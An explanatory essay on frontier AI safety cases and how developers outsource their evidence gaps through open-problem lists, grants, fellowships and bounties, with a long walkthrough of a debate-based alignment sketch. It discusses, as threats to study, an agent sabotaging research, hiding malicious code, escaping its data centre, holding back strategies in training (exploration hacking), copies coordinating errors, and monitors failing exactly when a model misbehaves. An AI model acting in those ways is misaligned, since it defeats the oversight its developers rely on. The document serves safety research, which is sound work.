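# Outsourcing gaps in AI safety cases: open-problem lists, grants, fellowships and bounties

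## What a safety case is and why developers look outside for missing evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries write safety cases before large decisions, such as whether to build or license a plant. In the last few years, AI companies and government institutes have started to draft them for frontier AI systems, the most capable current general-purpose models. The drafts contain gaps, which are claims, inferences or objections that current evidence does not settle. Companies and institutes work on many of these gaps themselves and publish others as research questions that they pay outsiders to answer.

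In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that under the safety case method, a system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The argument must establish an outcome ("the system is safe enough"), not just that a process was followed ("we ran the best available tests"). They trace the method to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had weakened confidence in checking a design against a list of rules. They report little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work. Critics complain of false assurance, since a good case is hard to write and review.

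### The parts, in one example

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the world. Claims near the top of a case are broad (the AI system cannot help cyberattackers), and claims near the bottom are narrow enough to check (it scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a particular set of tasks). An argument is the inference that connects one claim to another, or evidence to a claim. Evidence can be a test result, a proof, an expert's opinion or a development log. The paper adds a fourth part, the defeater, which is a statement that, if true, would invalidate part of the case or make its evidence insufficient. The other common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, divides much the same material into six kinds of building block.

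*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through one part of that cyber template with invented details. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It splits into a claim about conventional attacks, which a developer can test for, and a claim about novel attacks, which nobody can test for because nobody has thought of them yet. The argument about novel attacks instead relies on two claims, that the developer will detect any new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that an AI-enabled attack will not do more than a billion dollars of damage in that time.

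The seven-day claim rests on three smaller ones, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for shutting the model down. They support it only with a further assumption, which CAE calls a side-claim, that the steps follow one another without delay. The evidence for the shutdown step is a successful test of the protocol, which needs its own side-claim that the test resembled real conditions. Evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure would be a defeater, because it would make the successful test a much weaker guide to a real emergency.

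Doubts of this size add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a seven-component fragment of a safety case requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the case needs all of them; several separate arguments for the same claim might require less confidence in each. But a real case has far more than seven components. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, write that a full one could easily be hundreds of pages long, and that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably unachievable.

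### Four kinds of gap

It matters what sort of gap a developer has, because a person who can close one sort may be no use for another.

The most familiar kind of gap is missing data. In the example, the developer may have no record of how long its monitoring takes to flag an unfamiliar attack, so somebody has to measure it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes a real gap of this kind in *Our Research Agenda*. The institute does not yet know how much AI models help unskilled people carry out cyberattacks, and it plans studies that compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The obstacles are practical, since the studies need participants, money, and access to the model.

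Some gaps are unproved theorems, which testing alone will not settle. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on theory about a training method in which two AI systems argue before a judge. The method is useful only under a mathematical "stability assumption" about the questions the systems debate. A theorist could try to weaken that assumption without access to a frontier model.

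A safety case can draw an unsound inference from accurate data. Barrett and colleagues base their billion-dollar claim on history: no novel attack so far has cost more than a billion dollars in the week after its detection, so an AI-enabled one will not either. That inference could fail even if the historical record is accurate, because the worry is that AI might make attacks unlike past ones. The conventional half of the cyber case contains a similar step, in which a model fails a set of test tasks and the developer infers that it would do badly at real vulnerability discovery. More runs of the same test would not support that inference. Goemans and colleagues ask for separate support, from experts or from baseline experiments.

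The last kind of gap is the unanswered defeater, an objection that somebody has stated and nobody has met. Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. Unanswered defeaters overlap somewhat with unsupported inferences. The practical difference is that a stated defeater gives a researcher a specific objection to answer, and work that doesn't answer it doesn't count, however interesting it is.

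An open defeater does not necessarily invalidate a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for a worked case in a table and uses the unresolved ones to show where the case needs more evidence or argument. One exception is the possibility that working alongside AI agents will change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. The table marks this defeater as open and as one that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve. A research grant therefore cannot close it, and the developer can only decide whether to accept the risk.

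### Who has committed to safety cases

According to Buhl and colleagues' paper on debate, by May 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross set capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to producing similar documents. These commitments grew out of a more common promise to publish safety frameworks, which sixteen companies had made by 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve such policies in existence.

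A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and handling risk, whereas a safety case is an argument about one system. A framework tends to leave the hardest judgement open. For instance, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Somebody then has to argue that a particular model meets that standard. Legal duties have since led to more documents, such as the governance framework OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

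OpenAI moved closer to full safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) while it gathered, among other things, "more evidence of alignment". On 28 September the company published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

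OpenAI wants to require documentation that would "ideally" become a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, either inside the company or to the public.

Within that scope, the procedure is fairly demanding. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜 describes a "dissent report" in which someone other than the case's author looks for flaws in the case. The training team must reply to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each reviewer can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument, and a newly discovered problem that might invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause the affected training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, was encouraged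 but argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a company could do everything on OpenAI's list and still lack a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By November OpenAI said it had put this aspiration into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes it has introduced and describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed a similar requirement for other companies, under which developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models, which OpenAI finds harder as capabilities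 grow. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

If companies hold to this, a gap in a safety case delays training runs, which gives them a stronger reason to care who can fill it.

### Why go outside, and why not

One reason developers look outside is that they have too few people of their own. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warns that this gap is growing fast, and the institute is both hiring across its own teams and funding academics and non-profits. Another reason is that AI developers usually lack some of the relevant expertise. The institute already borrows hazard-analysis methods from nuclear power and aviation, and people who study emergencies are better placed to judge whether staff would follow an emergency protocol under pressure. Outsiders can also be more independent. Barrett and colleagues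 think that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and they recommend outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws in the reasoning.

OpenAI has taken some of that advice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that the company signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards in a programme meant to complement its safety cases.

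Outsourcing also has drawbacks. Outsiders lack context, and the organisation that sets the question cannot always supply it. The AI Security Institute, for example, says that the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing its full methods and objectives. Many questions also require access to models or data that developers do not share freely. Outside work is also slow by the industry's standards, so a correct answer can arrive after developers have moved on to the next model. Apollo's team will spend four months inside OpenAI, whereas less than a month passed between the launch of GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of its successor.

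### From a list of problems to paid programmes

Researchers were publishing AI safety problems for others to solve before AI safety cases appeared. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set out practical research questions but offered no money for work on them. One was scalable oversight, the problem of judging AI work that people cannot readily check themselves. The British government set up its AI safety institute in November 2023, and a year later institute staff helped write the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The institute later published its research agenda, partly to "galvanise other research bodies", and it now uses safety case sketches to look for weaknesses in the measures that keep AI systems under control. Funding followed, first through the institute's Challenge Fund and then through the Alignment Project, which supports research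 on making AI systems act as people intend.

Organisations that want outside help can now choose among open-problem lists, grants, fellowships, bounties and prizes. An open-problem list is a published set of questions that an organisation wants others to work on, such as the institute's research agenda. A list comes with no funding of its own, so the work depends on researchers who already have a salary and an interest in the question, or on a funder who pays for it.

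In a challenge grant, a funder awards money in advance, or against milestones, for a proposal that addresses a named question. The Challenge Fund, for example, offers academics and non-profits up to £200,000. The researcher proposes the method, and the funder pays largely for the attempt, so most of the money is gone if the attempt fails.

A fellowship pays a person to do research for a fixed period under a mentor, who usually shapes the project. An organisation can therefore take on someone with the right skills but no proposal, if it can spare a mentor.

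A bounty is paid only for a specified result, such as a demonstrated flaw in a safeguard. In a prize contest, judges pick the best entries after they are submitted. In both cases, researchers may work for months and earn nothing. The sponsor of a bounty must also say in advance exactly what counts as success. This is fairly easy for a broken safeguard but much harder for a claim such as "these test tasks represent real attacks", where the sponsor might not recognise a good answer until someone has written it.

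## Finding the gaps in a safety case

All of these arrangements need a question to start from, and one way to find one is to write the safety case before the evidence for it exists. In such a safety case sketch, the writer lists the claims a finished case would have to make and what would support each one, then notes where that support is missing. The AI Security Institute's May 2025 paper on debate is a good sketch to work through, because Buhl and colleagues left some of the evidence boxes in their diagram empty.

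### The setting and the four claims

The sketch describes a hypothetical company that uses a slightly superhuman language model for its own AI research. One copy of the model, the agent, works in an offline data centre. Staff send it a technical question, it runs for a fixed period (say, 12 hours for work that would take a human one or two weeks), and it returns something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. Another copy advises researchers but cannot run code. The sketch deals mainly with sabotage by the agent, which might fake data, rig an experiment or put a false claim in its paper.

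The company trains the model through debate. Two AI systems break a disputed claim into smaller and smaller subclaims, following a single branch until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge, so nobody reads the whole argument. The hope is that strong debaters focus on the weakest point, so that the result on one branch is evidence about the rest, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were good.

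The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to equilibrium, the point at which neither debater could earn more by changing its policy.
2. At equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about training needs a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can reach equilibrium, training records in which the gains have levelled off, and a reason to think they levelled off at the equilibrium and not somewhere worse. Buhl and colleagues offer little on that last point. They suspect the main danger is a system that fails to explore better strategies, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the box blank.

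People cannot check the agent's answers directly, which is why the company needs debate. To support the claim about wrong answers, Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which expands every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge to rule on every path. M would be far too large to run. They argue that debate gives almost the same outputs as M, which requires a proof, and that M's outputs would mostly be true even after slight disturbance. That requires evidence about human judges and about how far small doubts spread through an argument, and the second of these boxes is also blank.

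The claim about drift is the easiest to support. The company keeps training the agent while using it, with the same rewards as before. It has to show that this training happens often enough and reaches every copy.

The claim about harm needs threat modelling (a systematic study of how an attack could succeed) to estimate how many bad actions sabotage would require, and a calculation showing that the agent will take fewer. In the comments on the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, one of its authors called this "the weakest part", especially because the company's precautions might not work in practice. It is also unfinished, because the sketch says that the agent could hide malicious code in its output or escape from the data centre but does not argue against either. The advising copy would need its own safety case, as would the two copies in combination. Someone who looked only for missing evidence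 would overlook these gaps, because the arguments that the evidence would support do not exist yet.

### From holes to open problems

Buhl and colleagues group the gaps into five areas of open problems. The first, better debate protocols, comes mostly from objections to the claim about wrong answers. One is that a debater could use the same word in different senses in two branches, where no judge would see both. Empirical testing covers questions that theory cannot settle, such as whether training reaches equilibrium in practice and what counts as an "action" in the data centre. Most earlier experiments used a single dataset and shallow debates, so there is little evidence on either question.

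Exploration is a separate area that comes from the claim about training. High-stakes settings are another, because the claims about drift and harm both assume that a few mistakes are tolerable. Where one mistake could be a disaster, retraining afterwards is too late. The last area comes from the sketch's definition of honesty as giving correct answers. Nobody knows how far an agent that answers correctly will also act as its developers intend.

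The institute published these problems as part of its research agenda. Five of the gaps in the sketch are worth tracing back to where they arise in the argument, because they need different kinds of answers.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debater makes an obfuscated argument when it breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can tell which one is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. A standard test quickly shows that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but there is no known quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it loses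 because it would have to factor the number to identify which one.

The gap is in the step from M to debate. M would search every interval and find a factor, but a debate follows only one interval and probably finds nothing. Repairing this step requires a different set of rules and a proof that they work, rather than more records of models debating.

Buhl and colleagues relied on the rules of prover-estimator debate, which were unpublished when they wrote. In this kind of debate, one system (the prover) breaks up the claim, and the other (the estimator) only assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover then picks a probability it says is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose each subclaim says that one of ten intervals contains no factor, but one interval does contain a factor and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being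 false. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and it earns a correspondingly small reward. If it does the same in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point. But the estimator's computing needs grow exponentially with the number of subclaims in a step, so the prover has to limit each step to a few subclaims.

### Arguments that cannot survive small doubts

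An estimator can also defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts a little. An honest prover therefore needs arguments that survive small doubts, which is the stability assumption. In the corrected version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number, ρ. A step is ρ-stable if, for every δ, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × δ of changing when each subclaim has a probability of at most δ of being wrong.

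Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If the flawed quarter could be any of the favourable studies, each has a 25% chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. An argument with a hundred steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because an error in any step defeats it. A low ρ matters a great deal because the reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest prover shrinks with each level of the debate. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, on a scale where the last round is worth at most 1.

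This gap belongs in the blank box under the claim about wrong answers, but it threatens usefulness more than safety. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. If most research questions led to such arguments, the company would have a safe agent that seldom answered. In a companion post to the agenda, UK AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point. For instance, a system might begin by restating the question, and a mistake there would spoil everything that followed.

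### Judges who are wrong in the same way

M is only as good as the people who judge its smallest questions. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a mistake that most people make in the same direction will not, and a debater can learn to steer arguments towards it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can lead to this sort of systematic error.

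Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, narrows the problem by assuming that people are wrong about no more than a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones. He then lets the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the human answers to any set of questions within that fraction. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only if its argument survives every such attack, so the argument cannot depend on people being right about any particular small set of questions.

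The assumption is hard to specify because the fraction depends on which questions one counts. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could send them strange ones that fall almost entirely within the other 1%. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes provide a more accurate answer for comparison. Failing that, the company could raise the assumed error rate until the system stopped making progress on its tasks, then lower it a little. He admitted that this was not a great option. From a figure chosen that way, a reviewer would learn how high an error rate the company could assume without stalling the system, but very little about how often its judges are wrong. Closing this gap would take experiments on people as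 well as theory.

### Training that stops short of the best strategy

The proof applies only to a system that has reached equilibrium. If a system keeps avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward, its scores can level off before equilibrium. An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the system is not giving up much reward in this way. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain one and expect to need new methods for examining the model's internals. They still prefer this problem to detecting a secretly scheming system, because they can state it in terms of reward without defining scheming.

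One commenter on the sketch doubted that this made the task any easier. A guarantee for every system would have to ensure that an AI reveals anything it knows that people could verify, which might be almost as hard as aligning the AI in the first place. If so, one box in the diagram contains most of the original problem. The commenter thought partial solutions, for some cases and some levels of capability, were very doable. A request for research on exploration should therefore specify how capable a system the guarantee has to cover.

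### How many errors are too many?

The claim about harm depends on three quantities: the error rate, the number of actions in a run, and the number of bad actions that sabotage requires. Buhl and colleagues cannot tell which errors the judges would miss, so they treat every error as the most damaging one available. They leave the quantities as symbols, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and sabotage requires 10 bad ones. If the errors are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution.

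An error rate of 0.1% means one error per run on average, and the probability of 10 or more is about one in ten million. At 1%, the average is 10 errors, and the probability of 10 or more is about 54%. A developer that could measure the rate only to within a factor of ten would not know which situation it was in.

The lower figure is so low mostly because it assumes that errors are independent. An agent could instead make no errors in nine runs out of ten and exactly 10 errors in the other. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, but it could commit sabotage in one run out of ten, which is nearly a million times as often. This is the worst case at that average, because an agent that averages one error per run cannot make 10 errors in more than a tenth of its runs. To get back to one in ten million without assuming anything about how errors are distributed, the company would need an error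 rate of one in a billion.

The independence of errors is therefore a separate gap in the argument from a bound on the error rate to the conclusion that the rate is low enough. UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, whereas in the worst case for safety a model could "strategically control" them. In the sketch, staff reset the data centre so that errors cannot build up from one run to the next, but errors can still cluster within a run. Buhl and colleagues also concede that copies of the same system might coordinate across runs without communicating.

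Errors can also cluster when nobody intends it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI research agents share weights, data and training, which makes their mistakes more alike than those of human researchers. An agent that misunderstands a statistical test will probably misuse it every time.

### Which gaps to work on first

A sketch like this reveals more gaps than most organisations can work on. UK AISI warns that researchers tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter more overall. The structure of the safety case is a better basis for choosing which gaps to work on.

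A sensible first step is to work out how much depends on the gap, by tracing the argument upwards from it and asking what fails if the answer turns out badly. Without an exploration guarantee, the claim about training fails, and so does the bound on errors. Less would depend on any one gap if the case also drew on independent evidence from the model's behaviour and its internals, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. The value of closing one gap also depends on the other gaps. In the illustration, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the risk by a factor of about five million if errors are independent, but only by a factor of ten in the worst case, so work on the error rate is worth much more once someone has dealt with coordination.

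Whether a researcher can work on the gap separately also matters. UK AISI describes most of its questions as "parallelizable and modular", meaning that researchers can work on one without waiting for answers to the others, and a newcomer can understand it without the full safety case. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, hopes for subproblems defined clearly enough that many groups can try them at once.

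The organisation should also consider whether anyone could check an answer. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but judging whether a result on today's models is good evidence about a stronger model is a fuzzy one, and even experts can be systematically wrong on such questions.

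The gaps in the debate sketch come out roughly as follows. The entries are judgements and could change with a different design.

| Gap | If it stays open | Can someone work on it separately? | How could anyone check an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration guarantees | There is no bound on the error rate | Partly, for a stated level of capability | Tests on weaker models, which may not carry over |
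| Obfuscated arguments | Dishonest debaters can win | Yes | A proof, followed by experiments |
| Stability | The agent leaves too many questions unanswered | Yes | Proofs, and tests of how small changes affect outputs |
| Systematic human error | Debaters can exploit their judges | Partly, since the assumption about people must suit the protocol | Comparison with known answers, where there are any |
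| Independence of errors | A low error rate offers little protection | Hardly, since it depends on how the company runs the agent | Past runs, which would show accidental clusters but might miss planned ones |

The gaps that are easiest to hand over matter less to safety than some others. Stability is well suited to being worked on separately and checked, but the agent could be safe without it. Exploration and independence matter more, and an outsider would struggle to settle either. An organisation could rank its gaps by how much depends on them, then look for a piece of a high-ranking gap that someone can work on and check. Irving's post does this for human error. It starts with the unmanageable task of making judges reliable and ends with a question about protocols that a theorist can attempt.

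### Gaps that a sketch leaves out

A sketch starts from a particular approach, so it reveals only the gaps in that approach. If debate turns out not to work, much of the list might be irrelevant.

A commenter on UK AISI's post, who raised this point, did not expect debate to succeed but was glad that some of the resulting problems would be useful anyway. Someone who started from learning through human feedback, or from systems that plan with a model of the world, would have asked different questions. The commenter sorted the institute's problems into theorems about debate and attempts to formalise fuzzy notions, and suggested a category was missing. Some notions, such as systematic human error, may be too large to formalise first and apply afterwards. For those, researchers would have to study how a system could safely build up the concept or acquire it from another learned process.

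The institute's side replied, agreeing that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. They added that the exercise had made exploration look like a larger share of the whole problem than before, which was encouraging because exploration might be tractable. Pfau had gone further in a talk the previous month, saying he hoped that using a different oversight method in the same safety case would still lead to the same subproblems.

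Pfau is probably right about some of them. Unexplored strategies, biased judges and leftover errors that are not independent are problems for any method that rewards a model for good answers. Obfuscated arguments and stability are more closely tied to debate and similar methods. The missing category is a harder case for him, because swapping one oversight method for another would not produce it. It comes from doubting that researchers can formalise the problem in advance, and the institute's approach assumes that they often can.

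The institute's later work gives the objection some support. In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the debate sketch, started from a different plan, in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. They concluded that debate may fail under that plan because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. None of the five areas from 2025 includes that problem, although it also concerns debate.

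Research on a gap in a safety case may be useless if the organisation that paid for it later abandons that approach. The organisation can reduce this risk by sketching more than one safety case for the same danger and funding work on the gaps they share, though each extra sketch takes time. In 2024, Anthropic published several sketches of safety cases addressing sabotage and judged that none of them fully succeeded.

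## Writing and publishing a list of open problems

An organisation that outsources a gap must describe it to people who may never read the safety case. The list that UK AISI drew from its debate sketch in May 2025 shows how hard this is. Its seven empirical and seven theoretical items vary widely in quality, and the institute admitted that many were "not concrete enough to work on yet".

### What a problem statement needs

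A problem statement should begin with the claim in the safety case that the answer would support, because the claim determines how good the answer has to be. It should also give the assumptions that the solver may make. Otherwise one researcher might assume unlimited computing power and another a human judge with ten minutes, and nobody could combine their results. The statement should then explain what would count as an answer, including a negative one, and what model access and skills the work requires. It should end by summarizing what people have already tried.

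One of the more precise items on UK AISI's list concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would otherwise reinforce. The institute suggests freezing one debater after training and continuing to train its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's reward does not fall significantly, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. A researcher can work out from this which claim the experiment tests (that training came close to equilibrium), what to build and which result to look for.

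Even this item is incomplete, because UK AISI does not specify how large a fall would be significant. The test also assumes that the opponent explores properly. If both debaters are copies of a model that avoids certain strategies, further training will not uncover those strategies and the frozen debater will pass. A better version would either let the solver assume an honest opponent or require the solver to find one as part of the problem.

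The item on human input is much vaguer. UK AISI wants to know how to design the process by which people rule on subclaims during training, and it invites researchers to "propose and test some design options". A psychologist could spend a year on a careful study of group size, only to learn that the institute was worried about time pressure. A version with all the parts might look like this, with invented figures:

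> The debate safety case relies on people giving wrong rulings on only a small fraction of subclaims. How much does the design of the judging process change that fraction when a debater picks subclaims to mislead the judge? A study should compare at least three designs, such as one judge alone, a vote among three judges, and one judge with half an hour to look things up. It should assume that a judge sees one subclaim and its immediate context, never the whole debate, and that the debaters are current models. The researchers should know the correct answers to the subclaims, but the judges should not. The study should report each design's error rate and cost per ruling, both on ordinary subclaims and on ones that a debater picked. A design is worth adopting if it halves the error rate on the picked subclaims for no more than three times the cost of a single judge. A finding that no design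 does this would also answer the question. The work requires paid access to a model, but not its weights, and experience of running experiments on people. Most earlier debate experiments used a single dataset and shallow debates, so the study should cover at least two subjects and use debates with several rounds.

Stating the target also lets both sides work out how big the study must be. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a researcher needs about 430 independent rulings per design to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 5%, and about 4,700 to tell 1% from 0.5%. A safety case is likely to need the lower rates, so an organisation that asks only for "design options" may well get a competent study a tenth of the size it needed.

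The longer version takes more work to write, and someone at the institute would have to decide how much improvement is worth paying for. That is probably why published lists contain so few statements like it.

### How published lists compare

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) came out four months before the institute's list. Anthropic asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they considered important, then sorted the results into categories. It calls the list a "tasting menu" and offers no research support with it. The Alignment Project published its agenda in August 2025 to show applicants what it hoped to fund. Thinking Machines, which develops open-weight models that anyone can download and modify, published the newest company list, *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), on 24 August. It sets out seven directions for outside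 research.

The table covers one page of the Alignment Project's agenda, UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*.

| | Anthropic, January 2025 | UK AISI, May 2025 | UK AISI, post-training page of the agenda | Thinking Machines, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim the answer would support | A broad question for each topic | In the debate sketch, seldom in the item | A paragraph on why each problem matters | Easy to infer for the directions on open release |
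| What counts as an answer | One detailed testbed, otherwise loose | Clear for a few items | Seldom stated | A test for several directions |
| Access and skills | Seldom stated | A list of the specialists it wants to hear from | Implied by the methods | Fine-tuning, with credits from the company |
| Earlier work | Citations for most topics | A few pointers | Citations, with a separate heading for questions thought to be new | Citations beside most directions |

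All four lists group problems by topic rather than by safety-case claim, but some items come close to naming a claim. Thinking Machines has to decide how openly to release each model, and its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that release is irreversible. A safety case for release would have to claim that the model adds little to what attackers can already do. The research direction on marginal risk addresses that claim by examining which harmful capabilities the model enables beyond those that already exist. Another direction supports the claim that safeguards survive when users train the model further. A key test is whether the safeguards withstand kinds of attack that the researchers held back during development.

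Thinking Machines also anticipates some misleading results. It proposes training a model on defensive cyber skills and measuring how much this also helps attackers. The benefit to attackers might look small only because training had suppressed skills that they could restore, or because the model underperformed during testing. Either would be a defeater in a safety case. More lists should name such defeaters in advance, so that researchers know what their experiments must rule out.

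Thinking Machines' direction on reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers intended, only names a field of study. The company wants to know when the behaviour emerges and whether early signals predict it. Developers could not use even excellent research on this in a safety case until somebody decided what they should do on seeing such a signal.

Anthropic's list is similarly mixed. Its section on control covers the claim that safeguards would prevent a model from causing a catastrophe even if it tried. Anthropic warns that a monitor's failures might be concentrated in the episodes where the model misbehaves, which is the gap about independent errors in a new setting. Anthropic only refers readers to a blog for problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside a trained model.

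The Alignment Project's agenda has an item on how much further training it takes to remove bad behaviour discovered after deployment. The debate sketch needs this result because its claim about drift depends on the company retraining the agent often enough, but the item does not mention the connection. A later item reads, in full, "Utilising unlearning to remove scheming capabilities."

Other recent lists use different groupings. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) presents sixteen challenges, from training data to monitoring after release. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which took applications until 8 August 2026, draws on a report about the dangers of interacting AI agents, including collusion. A good answer on collusion would help address the worry that copies of the debate agent coordinate their errors, but only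 if someone noticed the connection.

Most of these organisations also welcome ideas that are not on their lists. This is sensible, since whoever wrote the list may have missed the best approach, but if any safety project qualifies, the list does little to direct research. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (Schmidt Sciences, 2026) offers a reasonable compromise by accepting proposals that don't match a listed question word for word, provided they clearly advance the scientific objective of that question's section. The equivalent for a safety case would be to let applicants change the question but require them to name the claim in the safety case that their work addresses.

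### Restating problems for other fields

UK AISI wrote its list largely for people who do not work on alignment. It planned to restate gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields, then find and fund specialists in those fields. The introduction to the Alignment Project's agenda, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, suggests that readers go straight to the questions for their own discipline. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI expects to need researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

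The institute restates the problem of systematic human error, for example, in terms of complexity theory, the study of what a computation can achieve with limited resources. Complexity theorists often reason about an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The institute treats the biased judge as an oracle that is sometimes wrong, so a theorist can work on the problem without knowing anything about psychology or AI companies.

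Anthropic turns much the same worry into an experiment for people who train models. Researchers start with a reward signal they trust and add systematic errors to it. They make sure the model understands the errors, perhaps by explaining them in its instructions, and train it on the flawed signal both with and without an oversight technique. They then score each version against the original signal. If the model gets 90% of questions right after training on the original signal, 60% after training on the flawed one, and 80% when the technique is added, the technique has recovered two-thirds of the loss. Anthropic does not set a figure for success, but teams that used the same model, questions and errors could at least compare results.

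Cognitive scientists would start by asking which mistakes human judges share and which ways of judging reduce them. Game theorists are better suited to the gap about training, because debate is a game and the claim is that both players are near equilibrium. UK AISI would also like learning theorists to help with that gap, but it warns that their standard results on reaching a near-optimum cover only convex problems (roughly, those where any local optimum is also the best overall). Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so UK AISI hopes for newer theory.

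Restating a problem risks losing the part that mattered. UK AISI would like "threshold theorems" for reasoning in ordinary language. In other settings, these theorems show how to make an unstable computation stable. A simple way to make a step more reliable is to repeat it. If a step goes wrong 5% of the time, doing it three times and taking the majority result reduces the error rate to about 0.7%.

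But that figure assumes that the three errors are independent. Three judges with the same blind spot, or three copies of one model, could still be wrong together 5% of the time. A theorist who kept the assumption of independence might prove a valid theorem that did nothing to close the gap in the safety case. Whoever restates the problem therefore has to say which of the field's usual assumptions the solver may not make, and few people know both the field and the safety case well enough to do that.

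### Is there work for ten times as many theorists?

In the post containing its list, UK AISI claims that the number of theorists working on alignment could grow "by an order of magnitude" on existing problems alone. This is somewhat at odds with its admission that many of the listed problems were not ready to work on.

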